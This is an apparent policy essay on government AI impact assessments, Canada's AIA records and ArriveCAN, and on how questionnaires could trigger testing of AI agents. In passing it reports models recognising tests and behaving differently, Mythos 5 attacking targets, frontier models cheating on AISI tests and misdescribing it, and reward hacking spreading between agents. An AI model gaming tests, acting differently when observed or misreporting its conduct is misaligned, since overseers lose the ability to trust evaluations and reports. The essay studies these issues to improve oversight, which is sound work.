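A low score may only mean that the testers chose a poor set-up, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* collects earlier examples. A simple scaffold raised one model's success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Another scaffold raised the share of a model's machine-learning solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. Evaluators therefore often treat a score as a lower bound on what an agent can do.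 If a questionnaire asked for test results, any reported failure would need to name the scaffold used.

Scores can also be too high. NIST describes agents that solve a task using information they wouldn't have in the real situation it imitates. A pay agent that found last year's corrected records during a test might score very well and then do much worse on new cases.

More troublingly, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree on whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised the tests. Good behaviour should carry over into ordinary use if it comes from better training, but not if it depends on recognising a test.

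Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July challenge as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting an attack as important evidence of a failure even if the model took its targets to be imaginary. This seems right, because the model reasoned the same way in the original July incident, when the people were real.

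More realistic tests would be harder for agents to recognize as tests. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* acknowledges that a completely realistic test without precautions could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. But it argues that current tests could become much more realistic without much extra danger, for example by giving agents harmless goals or using settings where damage is difficult. AISI's challenge had a harmless goal, but that didn't make it safe while the internet connection was open.

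Testing one agent alone is also unrealistic. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A department that carefully tests one agent and then installs fifty could therefore see behaviour that the test did not reveal.

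### Questions put to the models themselves

Asking a model what it would do takes far fewer resources than testing it as an agent. Many safety assessments work this way, usually with a few fixed answers. In one, the model plays a babysitter who can either expose the child to something lethal or keep the child safe.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model will act. In its example, a questionnaire tells a model at an AI company that a safer model will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent at the same company would find an email about an upgrade among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and would have to work out what the email meant for it and what it could do about it. It might then take many small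 steps, each harmless on its own, and adjust them as it saw the results. Its scaffold would also give it memory and help it plan, which can change how it reasons.

The paper is conceptual, reports no new experiments, and describes its evidence as preliminary, but some of that evidence is fairly strong. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out when they run as agents, even if nobody has tried to trick them.

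The July investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues supports the argument. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models aren't reliable about their past behaviour either. AISI caught all five frontier models cheating in its cyber tests, and when testers asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

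The paper's remedy is to run agents in realistic scenarios and check that the assessment works. Researchers could train a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether the assessment detects the misbehavior. If it doesn't, a clean result for an ordinary model is very weak evidence that the model behaves well.

These objections don't apply to an impact questionnaire that an official fills in. She reports facts about a project, such as where its data comes from, and makes commitments that a minister or a court can later hold her department to, rather than predicting what she would do in an imaginary scenario. She may be wrong or evasive, but someone can ask her for the documents. The two kinds of questionnaire could still be confused if a vendor gave a model a set of multiple-choice questions and published the result as a safety score. An official who copied that score into her form would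 be presenting a model's answers as evidence of an agent's conduct, so she should first ask whether anyone tested the agent by running it.

### Three hundred runs without a failure

Suppose a team has avoided all these problems. Its pay agent has the right tools and realistic cases, doesn't recognise the test, and completes 300 independent runs without touching a record it shouldn't. When a test has no failures, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of runs. Here that is just under 1%, so the agent could still fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 uses. This is an upper limit and the true number might be zero, but 300 runs aren't enough to tell. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limit, which is a quick way to estimate how many runs a stricter standard would need.

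| Independent runs without a failure | Upper limit for the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 uses at that limit | Cost at $50 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | $15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $150,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | $1.5 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 | $15 million |

The $50 estimate is for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, and a pay case would presumably cost far less. For a department, the bigger problem is probably finding 300,000 different cases. Repeating a few cases doesn't solve this. If the team ran 30 cases ten times each, and the agent always did the same thing on the same case, the team would have only 30 independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be 9.5%, or 9,500 failures in 100,000 uses.

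The July challenge illustrates how much the number of runs matters. Mythos 5 misbehaved at a rate of 9 in 43, so a tester who stopped after 20 runs would have had about a 99% chance of seeing it happen at least once. For the other models, whose rate was 1 in 79, that chance would have been 22%. Raising it to 95% would take about 235 runs, and few offices would continue that long if the first 20 showed no misbehavior.

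### What a test leaves to the form

A low failure rate doesn't establish that a department may use the agent. The pay agent could get every case right and still act unlawfully, for instance if the law required a particular official to authorise each payment, and testers would have no reason to notice. Canada's directive requires departments to consult their lawyers, and the AIA's audit questions cover whether the records show an authorised decision-maker.

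The tester also has to know whose cases to include. If employees on long-term sick leave make up 1% of the backlog, a random sample of 300 would contain about three of them, and an agent that got most of their cases wrong might still pass. The EU's rights assessment requires the deployer to identify the groups the system is likely to affect, and testers could at least use that list to choose cases.

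The 1,000 possible failures also count equally, whatever their effects on people. The pay office can send the missing money if it notices an underpayment the next day, but after four months the employee may have fallen behind on the rent, and the correction won't undo an eviction. A test on a copy of the database can show that staff can restore a record, but not whether the effects on employees are reversible, which PSPC had to judge on its form.

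An employee with a wrong payment also needs a way to contest it. PSPC answered "No" to the form's question about whether employees would have one. Testing the assistant on more cases wouldn't have revealed that gap, because it was in the department's plans, not the software.

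## What happened to completed assessments

PSPC's "No" is public because Canadian departments must publish the final results of their AIAs. Neither the US nor the EU requires as much disclosure, so Canada has the best record of how officials use such a form. That record can show that a department never completed the form, a problem better questions won't fix, or that it completed the form but missed the risk that later caused harm.

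### Counting the published assessments

Early on, departments had submitted only one AIA, which the Treasury Board itself had written, according to a Globe and Mail finding reported in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The Treasury Board said more would appear on the government's open data portal as they became available.

Departments had published 18 by April 2024, five years after the directive's launch, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. Kaye, in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a study for the World Privacy Forum, counted 22 in August 2024. The Open Government Portal shows at least five more since then:

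- the border agency's Remote Reporting programme, which involves a smartphone app and facial recognition (November 2024)
- a programme that helps people repay student loans (May 2025)
- facial recognition for passports (August 2025)
- an AI-generated report for officers in the Temporary Foreign Worker Program (October 2025)
- a tool that helps process study permit extensions (November 2025)

That makes at least 27, if Kaye's count was complete, and the real total could be higher.

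Kaye attributes nearly half of the 22 published assessments to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). The department had published seven by December 2023, according to its reply to a parliamentary question in IRCC's *CIMM* (2023). Even so, its public list of its own tools, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, links to AIAs for only some of them. The published assessments are therefore a poor sample of government AI. They mostly show how a few departments with many applications to process have used the form.

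### Why most registered systems may not need one

In November 2025 the government released its first AI Register, a list of 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* analysed every entry. Its four researchers counted the systems by department, users, developer and stage, then coded the descriptions for what they revealed about decisions, procedures and staff discretion. One researcher did the first round of coding, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They didn't calculate how often independent coders would have agreed, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations. The researchers studied what departments wrote about their systems and didn't test the systems themselves.

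Only 27 AIAs were completed, equal to 6.6% of the 409 systems. Many of those systems don't need a published assessment, so this figure doesn't show that departments skipped more than nine in ten required assessments.

About 44% of the systems were still in development, and a department doesn't have to publish the final AIA until a system is about to go into production. About 39%, or roughly 160 systems, were in production. Government employees are the intended users of 86% of all the systems, and many of those tools translate text, search legal databases or help write code. The directive covers a tool only if it makes or supports an administrative decision. The Register also includes a fraud-detection system at the Canada Revenue Agency, an agency the directive doesn't bind, and it may include systems that departments acquired before April 2020.

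A tool for employees can still need an AIA. One example is the report for the Temporary Foreign Worker Program, which officers read when they assess an employer's application. The "primary users" column is therefore not enough to work out how many assessments are missing. The other columns that *Bureaucratic Silences* lists, such as data sources and vendor, aren't enough either, and none of them gives an impact level.

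The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, shows the difficulty. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the Register, but its entry contains almost nothing about what officers do with a flag. If a flag leads to a decision about a traveller, the system supports an administrative decision, though it might still be exempt because of its age or its national security purpose.

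The compliance rate depends almost entirely on how many systems need an assessment, which is unknown. A generous assumption is that all 27 published AIAs belong to systems in production. Departments have then published 90% of the required assessments if only 30 of the roughly 160 systems in production need one, and 17% if all of them do. Another count has the same problem. *Bureaucratic Silences* cites the Tracking Automated Government register, from the Starling Centre at Western University, as finding that only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. That would be a serious failure only if most of the other 291 needed one.

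The Register also has gaps. Chinook, a tool that IRCC has used in processing visa and permit applications, doesn't appear under that name. According to the OECD, the government assembled this early version of the Register partly from AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system that no department assessed and no outsider had heard of could easily be missing from both the Register and the list of AIAs.

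For general-purpose models, the exclusions matter more than the compliance rate. The capabilities departments report most often are language processing, large language models and generative AI. For example, the broadcasting regulator built a chatbot called CANChat, which several other departments have adopted or adapted. All of them could legally use it for drafting and summarising without an AIA, so the tools with the widest range of possible uses are probably among the least likely to have a completed form.

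### Who decides whether the rule applies

There is some direct evidence that departments have not done assessments they should have done. The Globe and Mail found that the Department of National Defence had failed to carry out an AIA or a privacy assessment, according to Research Money. Usually, though, an outsider who finds no assessment can't tell whether the department broke the rule or decided it didn't apply.

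New York City's law on hiring algorithms raised the same problem on a larger scale. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports (from fewer than 5% of the employers) and 13 notices. Because the law leaves employers to judge whether their tool is covered, Wright and colleagues concluded that a missing audit can't prove a violation, a situation they called "null compliance".

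An employer that publishes an unfavorable audit also risks a lawsuit. It can avoid that risk by deciding that its tool is out of scope and publishing nothing. Public agencies have less to fear from lawsuits, but the work of completing an assessment still gives them a reason to read the rules narrowly.

The United States government has a similar weak point. Agencies must report waivers to OMB, but a use that an agency never classifies as high-impact often leaves much less of a record. Counting waivers would therefore miss what may be the more common way to avoid testing. The agency lists where Quinn Anex-Ries saw OPM's reasoning suggest that this happens, but they don't show how often.

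None of this tells us whether the questions are any good. For that, the completed forms are the place to look.

### Scores and levels

Four assessments with full scores illustrate the range. The "backlog" model sorted old employment insurance claims once, and the "workload" model was built to keep sorting them.

| System | Form version | Raw impact score | Mitigation score | Impact level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
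| Employment insurance backlog model | 0.9.1 | 27 | 27 | II |
| Employment insurance workload model | 0.10.0 | 30 | 29 | I |
| Work permit sorting tool | 0.10.0 | 52 | 35 | II |
| Pay assistant | 0.10.0 | 54 | 38 | II |

Three more were rated Level II but had no score to compare: IRCC's tools for spousal applications and for overseas visitor visas, and the text-scanning feature of ArriveCAN, the app that travellers used to enter Canada during the pandemic. Six of the seven were therefore at Level II and one was at Level I. None reached Level III, where a person must make the final decision. Officers do make the final decision when they use the immigration tools, but that was the department's choice. The seven are a small sample and not a random one, but it would be interesting to know how often any department's assessments have reached Level III.

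In the first two rows, the model with the higher score has the lower level, partly because the form changed between the two assessments. On version 0.10.0, 30 points is 23.8% of the maximum, just inside Level I. If version 0.9.1 used the same percentage bands, its maximum must have been below 108 for 27 points to reach Level II.

But the answers changed too. The same analyst completed both forms for the employment department, and both models classify requests to recalculate a claim as "increase", "decrease" or "no change". The Government of Canada published both sets of answers, so readers can trace every point.

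| Question | Backlog model | Workload model |
|---|---|---|
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes: 3 | No: 0 |
| Role of the automation | Replaces a human decision: 3 | Partial automation: 2 |
| Does it interface with other IT systems? | No: 0 | Yes: 4 |
| What if the department doesn't deploy it? | No such question | Service suffers: 2 |
| Effect on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | No such question | Little: 1 |
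| All other risk answers | 21 | 21 |
| **Raw impact score** | **27** | **30** |

If the analyst had answered "Yes" again to the question on public scrutiny, the workload model would have scored 33 points, or 26.2%, and been at Level II. The department would then have needed an outside review, which Level I doesn't require.

The department may have had a good reason, such as expecting a lot of attention when it first let a model close old claims and much less once that had gone smoothly. But neither form gives a reason, and it isn't obvious that employment insurance attracts little public attention. So one judgement about public mood, unrelated to what the model can do, determined whether an outsider would examine it.

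### A test result that nobody had to question

Both forms report that the model identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. The backlog form adds that only about 10% of recalculations lead to any change, which makes the 90% figure much less impressive.

About 90% of claims don't change, so a rule that labelled every claim "no change" without using the evidence would be right about 90% of the time. The department's figure might instead mean that the model correctly labels 90% of the claims that don't change, but the rule would correctly label all of them. Or it might mean that 90% of the claims the model labels "no change" really don't change, and the rule would match that too. On any of these readings, the published figure doesn't show that the model is better than no model.

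The model may well be better. A good test would measure how many of the claims that should be changed are caught by the model, and the department may have an unpublished figure for this. But an analyst could answer every question in the questionnaire accurately, publish the result and still leave readers unable to judge whether the model is better, which is what they would most want to know.

The second form also omits the amounts people could lose, though it still includes the worst case. In the first, the analyst estimated that a person wrongly denied an increase would lose $300 in the median case and $900 on average. The second model was for continuing use, in a programme that generates around 300,000 recalculations a year. Suppose it closed 100,000 of them, 10% wrongly, and half of those mistakes were missed increases. At an average of $900 each, 5,000 people would be owed $4.5 million.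 "Little to no impact" may fairly describe most individual losses, but the score has no way to account for the total.

This is evidence of the second kind of failure, in which a form is completed but a risk goes unexamined. It concerns a single-task classifier, which is far easier to test than an agent.

### What an assessment changed

It is difficult to find a design decision in these records that the AIA clearly caused. For example, the work permit tools can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anyone or recommend refusal, and a quality check compares their approvals with what officers would have decided. The limit on refusals is sensible, and the department relied on it to justify its low impact ratings, but the published form doesn't record why the department introduced it. It might have done so because of the AIA, because its lawyers insisted, or because refusals are harder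 to automate.

The two employment insurance forms allow a small before-and-after comparison, and three gaps recorded on the first were still open on the second. On the first, the analyst answered "No" to questions about whether the model could give reasons, whether users could send feedback and whether there was a process to control access to the system, and the answers were the same on the second. The mitigation score rose from 27 to 29 because the department had submitted the project to a government architecture board and because the newer form gave a point for removing personal identifiers.

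Cancellations would be the most dramatic effect, but they are nearly invisible in the public record. A department publishes the final AIA for a system it is about to use. If a team gave up at the design stage because of a bad score, there might never be a final AIA to publish. The absence of cancelled projects from the portal is therefore very weak evidence of how many bad ideas the form has stopped.

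Updates are easier to look for, but a recently modified record doesn't necessarily mean a new assessment. The portal shows when each record was last modified, and several dates are recent. The ArriveCAN record was last modified on 21 November 2024, more than two years after the border rules it served had ended, when nobody was reassessing ArriveCAN's scanner. The record for the AIA questionnaire has the same date, and a veterans' benefit record was modified the day before, so someone was probably tidying up the catalogue. The Open Government Portal records for a passport project and a programme for Ukrainians were last modified in mid-2025, which may or may not reflect new assessments.

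The difference matters because a new safeguard doesn't change a project's impact level by itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat allows the level to change only when the department completes a new AIA with updated information. The pay assistant's two published versions show that real updates happen, though its risk score didn't change.

### Peer review

Outside review is the part of the Canadian system most likely to catch an answer like the 90% figure. For the first few years, the public had little way of knowing whether this review worked. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that departments had no duty to release information about completed reviews, and that the directive didn't specify when a review should happen. The timing for publishing the AIA itself was also unclear and depended mostly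 on ad hoc guidance.

A review is unlikely to change much if it comes after the design is settled and nobody outside the department reads it. The Secretariat identified this problem itself, and the rule changed. Version 0.9.1 of the form required a Level II project to get a review from one of several kinds of expert or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Under version 0.10.0, a department that consults an expert must also publish the full review or a plain-language summary.

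Some reviews are now public. According to the Government of Canada record, IRCC's assessment of a tool for sorting visitor record applications comes with an executive summary of the review, which was prepared by Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department. The directive allows one part of the government to review another, and a federal reviewer may get better access to the system than a professor would. But a department that expects to need a favour in return may be less strict. The portal also lists peer review among the keywords for the passport facial recognition assessment and for a work permit model.

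For an agent, it would matter more whether the reviewer ran the system or only read the documents. The directive defines acceptable reviewers by who they are, and the conditions printed with the Level II results don't include running the system.

### Whether quality has improved

The officials in charge think the assessments have improved. Kaye interviewed two of them in March 2024: Benoit Deshaies, who directed the responsible data and AI team at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, and Dawn Hall, a policy adviser. Deshaies said that quality had risen over five years but still varied. IT departments had often completed the early forms alone, and he thought technical staff without a background in law or social effects might be poorly equipped to complete them. Hall said that IRCC's assessments had improved as the department involved more kinds of specialists.

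This is believable, and it fits the idea that respondents need to know the answers. A lawyer will notice a missing right of appeal that a programmer would overlook. However, both officials were describing a process they run, and neither offered a measure of quality. The process they described also has a weakness, because departments don't have to work with Deshaies's team, and he found that assessments are more robust when they do. His team meets departments online every month to answer questions, which presumably helps those that attend.

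A group of lawyers, programme staff and programmers may not include anyone who knows how to test an agent. The improvement that Deshaies and Hall describe should make answers about people's rights more accurate, but it is less likely to uncover an unknown capability.

The most convincing evidence that the forms are useful comes from one of their critics, Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia. He relies on IRCC's assessments because they are the main public source on systems that affect his clients. In 2024 the department published an analysis of how a youth work permit tool affects different groups, alongside the tool's AIA. Tao called the disclosure "unheard of". Lawyers had asked for such documents before, with little success. From this one they learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

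So publication gave outsiders information they could use, as Selbst had predicted, but it has limits. In the work permit assessment, IRCC answered "No" when asked whether the algorithm would be a trade secret, which added no risk points. Elsewhere on the form, it says the rules are withheld from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Both statements can be true, since a government's confidential rules aren't a trade secret in the commercial sense. But an applicant whose case is sorted into the slower group still can't see the rules used to decide that.

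### ArriveCAN's mistaken quarantine orders

In the summer of 2022, the ArriveCAN app sent about 10,200 travellers incorrect instructions to quarantine. The app had a published Level II AIA, but the case is more complicated than an assessment failing to foresee a harm.

The AIA covered one ArriveCAN feature, which scanned a traveller's proof of vaccination and used text recognition to read it, according to the Government of Canada's record. The actual failure was different from the obvious risk, which was that the scanner would fail to read a valid document.

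The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) describes a defect in version 3.0 of the app on Apple devices. If a traveller selected the people on the trip, saved the form and came back later to finish it, the app didn't calculate whether she was exempt from quarantine and left the value at its default, "false". It then sent her notices to quarantine and report her health, with a warning of fines of up to $5,000. Public health staff could phone her if she didn't respond.

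| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | The Public Health Agency completes the AIA for proof-of-vaccination scanning |
| By 27 April 2022 | The border agency's contact page has a form for vaccinated travellers who receive quarantine notices |
| 28 June 2022 | The border agency releases version 3.0 |
| 14 July 2022 | The agency identifies the defect |
| 20 July 2022 | The agency releases a corrected version |
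| 26 July 2022 | The Public Health Agency emails the affected travellers |
| 30 May 2023 | The border agency reports that it has corrected its records, after first refusing |

The Public Health Agency had assessed the app's document scanner, but the saved form that failed was a different part of the app. It would be unfair to criticise the assessment for not predicting a bug in the save button, particularly since a later version introduced it.

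One part of the assessment does bear on the failure. The Public Health Agency had justified its low rating partly by saying that the effects of ArriveCAN's outputs were brief and reversible. Its example was a document that the app couldn't read, which a border officer would inspect by hand before deciding. The reasoning was sound for that example, but in June 2022 officers couldn't correct the app's mistake because they couldn't see it. They used a separate program that made its own calculation and correctly showed the travellers as exempt. Officers changed a record only if something on their screens looked wrong. Nothing looked wrong, so they let the travellers through, and the app sent the notices anyway.

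The AIA includes a question on whether people can override the system's decisions. A truthful "Yes" wouldn't have exposed this fault, because officers could override what they saw. Someone would have had to ask whether the officer's decision was the one that reached the traveller. The same fault could easily occur in an agent that shows an employee a summary for approval but acts on other information.

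A new assessment might have prompted that question. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the only AIA they knew of was done a year and a half after the app was introduced, and that the government hadn't done new ones for later major updates. The witness blamed the error on a June update that added an advance customs declaration to the Apple version, though the Commissioner's report doesn't link the error to that update. The report lists 177 releases across three platforms in two and a half years, or about six a month. No department would answer 106 questions for every release, and most releases were presumably trivial, but someone had to identify the ones that weren't.

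Testing didn't catch the defect either. The border agency ran more than 1,800 test cases on version 3.0, and over 2,700 more to check that older functions still worked. The defect affected 0.5% of submissions during the period. If the 1,800 cases had been a random sample of real use, about nine would have triggered it, and the chance of missing it would have been roughly one in 8,000. Testers choose their cases deliberately, not at random, but the miss still suggests that the tests were unlike real use in at least one important way, or that nobody checked which notices went out afterwards. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that no agency can find every error before release, but saw no evidence that returning to a saved form was unusual.

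The government's help desk also knew that travellers could receive mistaken quarantine notices. A contact form for such notices existed two months before the faulty release, and since May support staff had been telling vaccinated callers to ignore them. Yet the AIA still described an officer who would correct mistakes. The agency found the defect through travellers' complaints, more than two weeks after the release.

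The agency later added 100 tests of the save feature. The Commissioner recommended a broader rule, under which an automated system shouldn't be able to act against a person by default and an identifiable official should have to take an active step, such as selecting an option or signing a form, before any consequence follows. Such a rule would have stopped the notices even though nobody had foreseen the bug.

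## Questionnaires that trigger testing

A questionnaire can also guard against unforeseen faults if its answers determine which tests a department must run, because the person filling it in doesn't need to know the results. In the United States, OMB's memorandum already does this crudely by requiring a test for any use classified as high-impact. None of the government forms described so far has every part of a fuller design, but most of the parts exist somewhere.

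### Questions about permissions

Trigger questions work best when they cover what the organisation has given the agent, such as its tools, permissions and freedom to act alone, because officials can check this. For example, an official can find out whether an agent has a password for the payment system, since someone had to issue it, but may not know whether the agent could get past another agency's access controls.

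Singapore has the most developed list of such questions. It launched a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The risk factors in the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the media and technology regulator IMDA, include whether an agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, whether staff can undo its actions, and whether it plans its own steps or follows a fixed procedure. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that the framework lists types of harm but doesn't sort systems into risk classes as the EU does. Each organisation has to devise its own levels and decide what each one requires.

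In joint guidance published in May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended classifying each of an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). This is more precise than classifying the whole system, since one agent might both look up an address and delete the record that contains it.

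Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, propose a form on which developers declare what an agent can do by itself with its tools. A central team then checks the answers. They prefer this to a list of tools because one tool can allow many actions, while competing search tools all allow the same one. One item they list, "official communication", covers an agent that writes to outsiders on the organisation's behalf without human oversight. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) proposes starting with a full catalogue of the tools, programming interfaces and resources an agent can reach. The catalogue takes longer, but the central team could check the declaration against it.

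Good questions can still feed a bad formula. *Recursive Governance* (2026) calculates an agent's risk as

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

where I is impact (up to 10), A is autonomy (up to 5) and T is the risk from its tools (up to 20). Scores below 15.2 fall in the lowest of three tiers. The worst possible set of tools adds only 8 points, so an agent with those tools, full autonomy and an impact rating of 2 scores 14 and stays in the lowest tier. The impact rating is the respondent's guess, and she may be guessing low because she doesn't know what the agent can do. A trigger avoids this problem if it works separately from the total. For example, permission to send messages outside the organisation could require a test whatever the other answers are.

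### Unknown answers

On risk questions, Canada's form gives an unknown answer the lowest score. A questionnaire designed to trigger testing would instead give "unknown" the highest score or require a test. The closest existing rule is probably from Singapore's IMDA, which treats a vendor's lack of transparency as making harm more likely and suggests blocking an agent by default when it attempts a new kind of action that no policy covers.

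However, "No" would still be the easiest answer. If "unknown" requires three weeks of testing and "No" requires none, some officials will answer "No" when they don't know. The form could accept "No" only with a reason that someone can check, either that a technical control blocks the action or that a test looked for it and didn't find it. A "No" without such a reason would count as "unknown". IMDA prefers technical controls to instructions, so it would remove an agent's access to a tool rather than just tell the agent not to use it. In its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it also advises organisations to attempt forbidden actions before launch to confirm that the restrictions work.

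The invented figures from the chain of conditions give a rough idea of the benefit. In that example, respondents knew about a risk three times in ten, and the form caught 4.3% of risks. Suppose instead that they know the agent's permissions nine times in ten, and the test that follows reveals the risk six times in ten. The knowledge factor rises from 0.3 to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the form catches 7.8% of risks. The example also assumed that an answer changed the outcome four times in ten. If a failed test blocked the launch nine times in ten, the form would catch 17.5%. Most risks would still get through, mainly because the scope and the questions haven't improved. But for an emergent capability, the knowledge factor was about zero, and now it depends on how good the test is.

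### Results in place of "yes"

A team that ran 20 easy test cases and a team that ran 3,000 difficult ones would both answer "Yes" to "Have you tested the agent?" A better questionnaire would require teams to attach their test results.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes something close to this. A team must produce certain documents before moving from one development phase to the next. The first set includes a risk assessment and an analysis of threats specific to agents. The team must also design the agent's tool permissions, a requirement for which the paper finds no explicit equivalent in NIST's framework. Riskier agents require more evidence. A low-risk agent may need only a light self-assessment, while one used in medicine or to control infrastructure needs a formal safety analysis and independent red-teaming.

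The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners can help decide what the attachment should contain. They recommend testing an agent at different levels of autonomy, with different tools and models, and with and without other agents. They also recommend elicitation to look for unexpected or emergent abilities. A reader would therefore need to know the model version, tools, permissions, number of distinct cases, number of failures, and the threshold the team set beforehand. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* also recommends breaking the results down by stage of the work. This helps with repairs because it shows where the agent failed, for example in writing a letter or in addressing it.

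### Changes and incidents that reopen the file

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is a voluntary international standard for AI impact assessments. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), lists changes that should make an organisation consider a new assessment. The list includes changes to the system's intended use, users, data, complexity, performance and operating environment, but doesn't name tools or permissions. The organisation should reassess before it makes the change. That order is right for an agent that could do damage on its first day with a new tool.

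IMDA's suggested triggers include model updates, tool modifications and anomalous behaviour. A small prompt change can get a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. Someone also has to notice the change. At PwC Singapore, the team that builds the firm's report-drafting agents watches for model changes so that users don't have to.

A fixed review date is still necessary, because risk can grow around an agent that hasn't changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents begin to rely on its outputs. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to approve payments.

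Incidents should also reopen the risk assessment. IMDA advises organisations to return to it when monitoring finds an anomaly. The joint guidance prioritises reviewing cases where a control stopped the agent or a person refused its request. These near misses show what an agent tends to attempt, without anyone being harmed. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) suggests grouping failures by type before rating their severity, which helps to distinguish isolated failures from patterns. If incidents had reopened assessments, the early complaints about ArriveCAN's quarantine notices could have led to a reassessment of the app.

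### What organisations have tried

Companies have tried parts of this design, mostly inside their own offices. Dayos, which builds workplace agents, used three questions to sort every kind of IT request it receives: how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with a human audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licences, but IMDA's account gives no error rate. The case shows that a company can sort an agent's work this way, but not that the sorting prevents harm.

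The pharmaceutical company MSD comes closer to a questionnaire that triggers tests. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to a more senior technical review, with testing "where appropriate". IMDA doesn't report the test results.

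*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates what an agent can do separately from how much autonomy it may have. In two deployed applications, the organisation allowed one level less autonomy than the agent's capability would have supported. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, limited access differently, at first giving coding agents only to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. The problems it reports from that phase are fairly mundane, such as network settings and too many requests for human approval.

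The most useful findings come from a test programme that Google and three Singapore government agencies launched in August 2025, described in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents*. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the programme covered three public-sector uses over four months. In one, an agent helped people apply for social assistance, and testers checked whether it would leave out personal details that the application didn't need. IMDA reports that the agent included such details in a significant number of cases. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant, or treated using everything it had received as mandatory.

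An official filling in a form could have truthfully answered that this agent used only information the applicant had provided, which would have sounded reassuring. Neither this programme nor the companies' accounts compare similar projects with and without a trigger form, so the case for such forms rests mostly on reasoning and on what tests can find when run.

### An illustration: an agent that sends benefit letters

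The following example and its figures are invented. A benefits office wants an agent to read claimants' files and send 20,000 letters a month. The letters ask for missing documents and explain decisions that officials have already made. The agent can't change files or payments.

| Question and answer | Test the answer triggers | Pass criterion | Change that reopens the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
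| Can it contact people outside the office without approval? **Yes** | Process 3,000 different test files, with all letters going to a dummy mailbox | No letter goes to the wrong person | A new type of letter or a new channel, such as text messages |
| Can it read sensitive data? **Yes, including medical notes** | Process 600 files that contain irrelevant medical and family details | No letter includes those details | Access to another database |
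| Can it change records or payments? **No, its account is read-only** | Order the agent to make changes in a copy of the system, and attempt them directly from its account | Every attempt fails and appears in the log | Any new permission |
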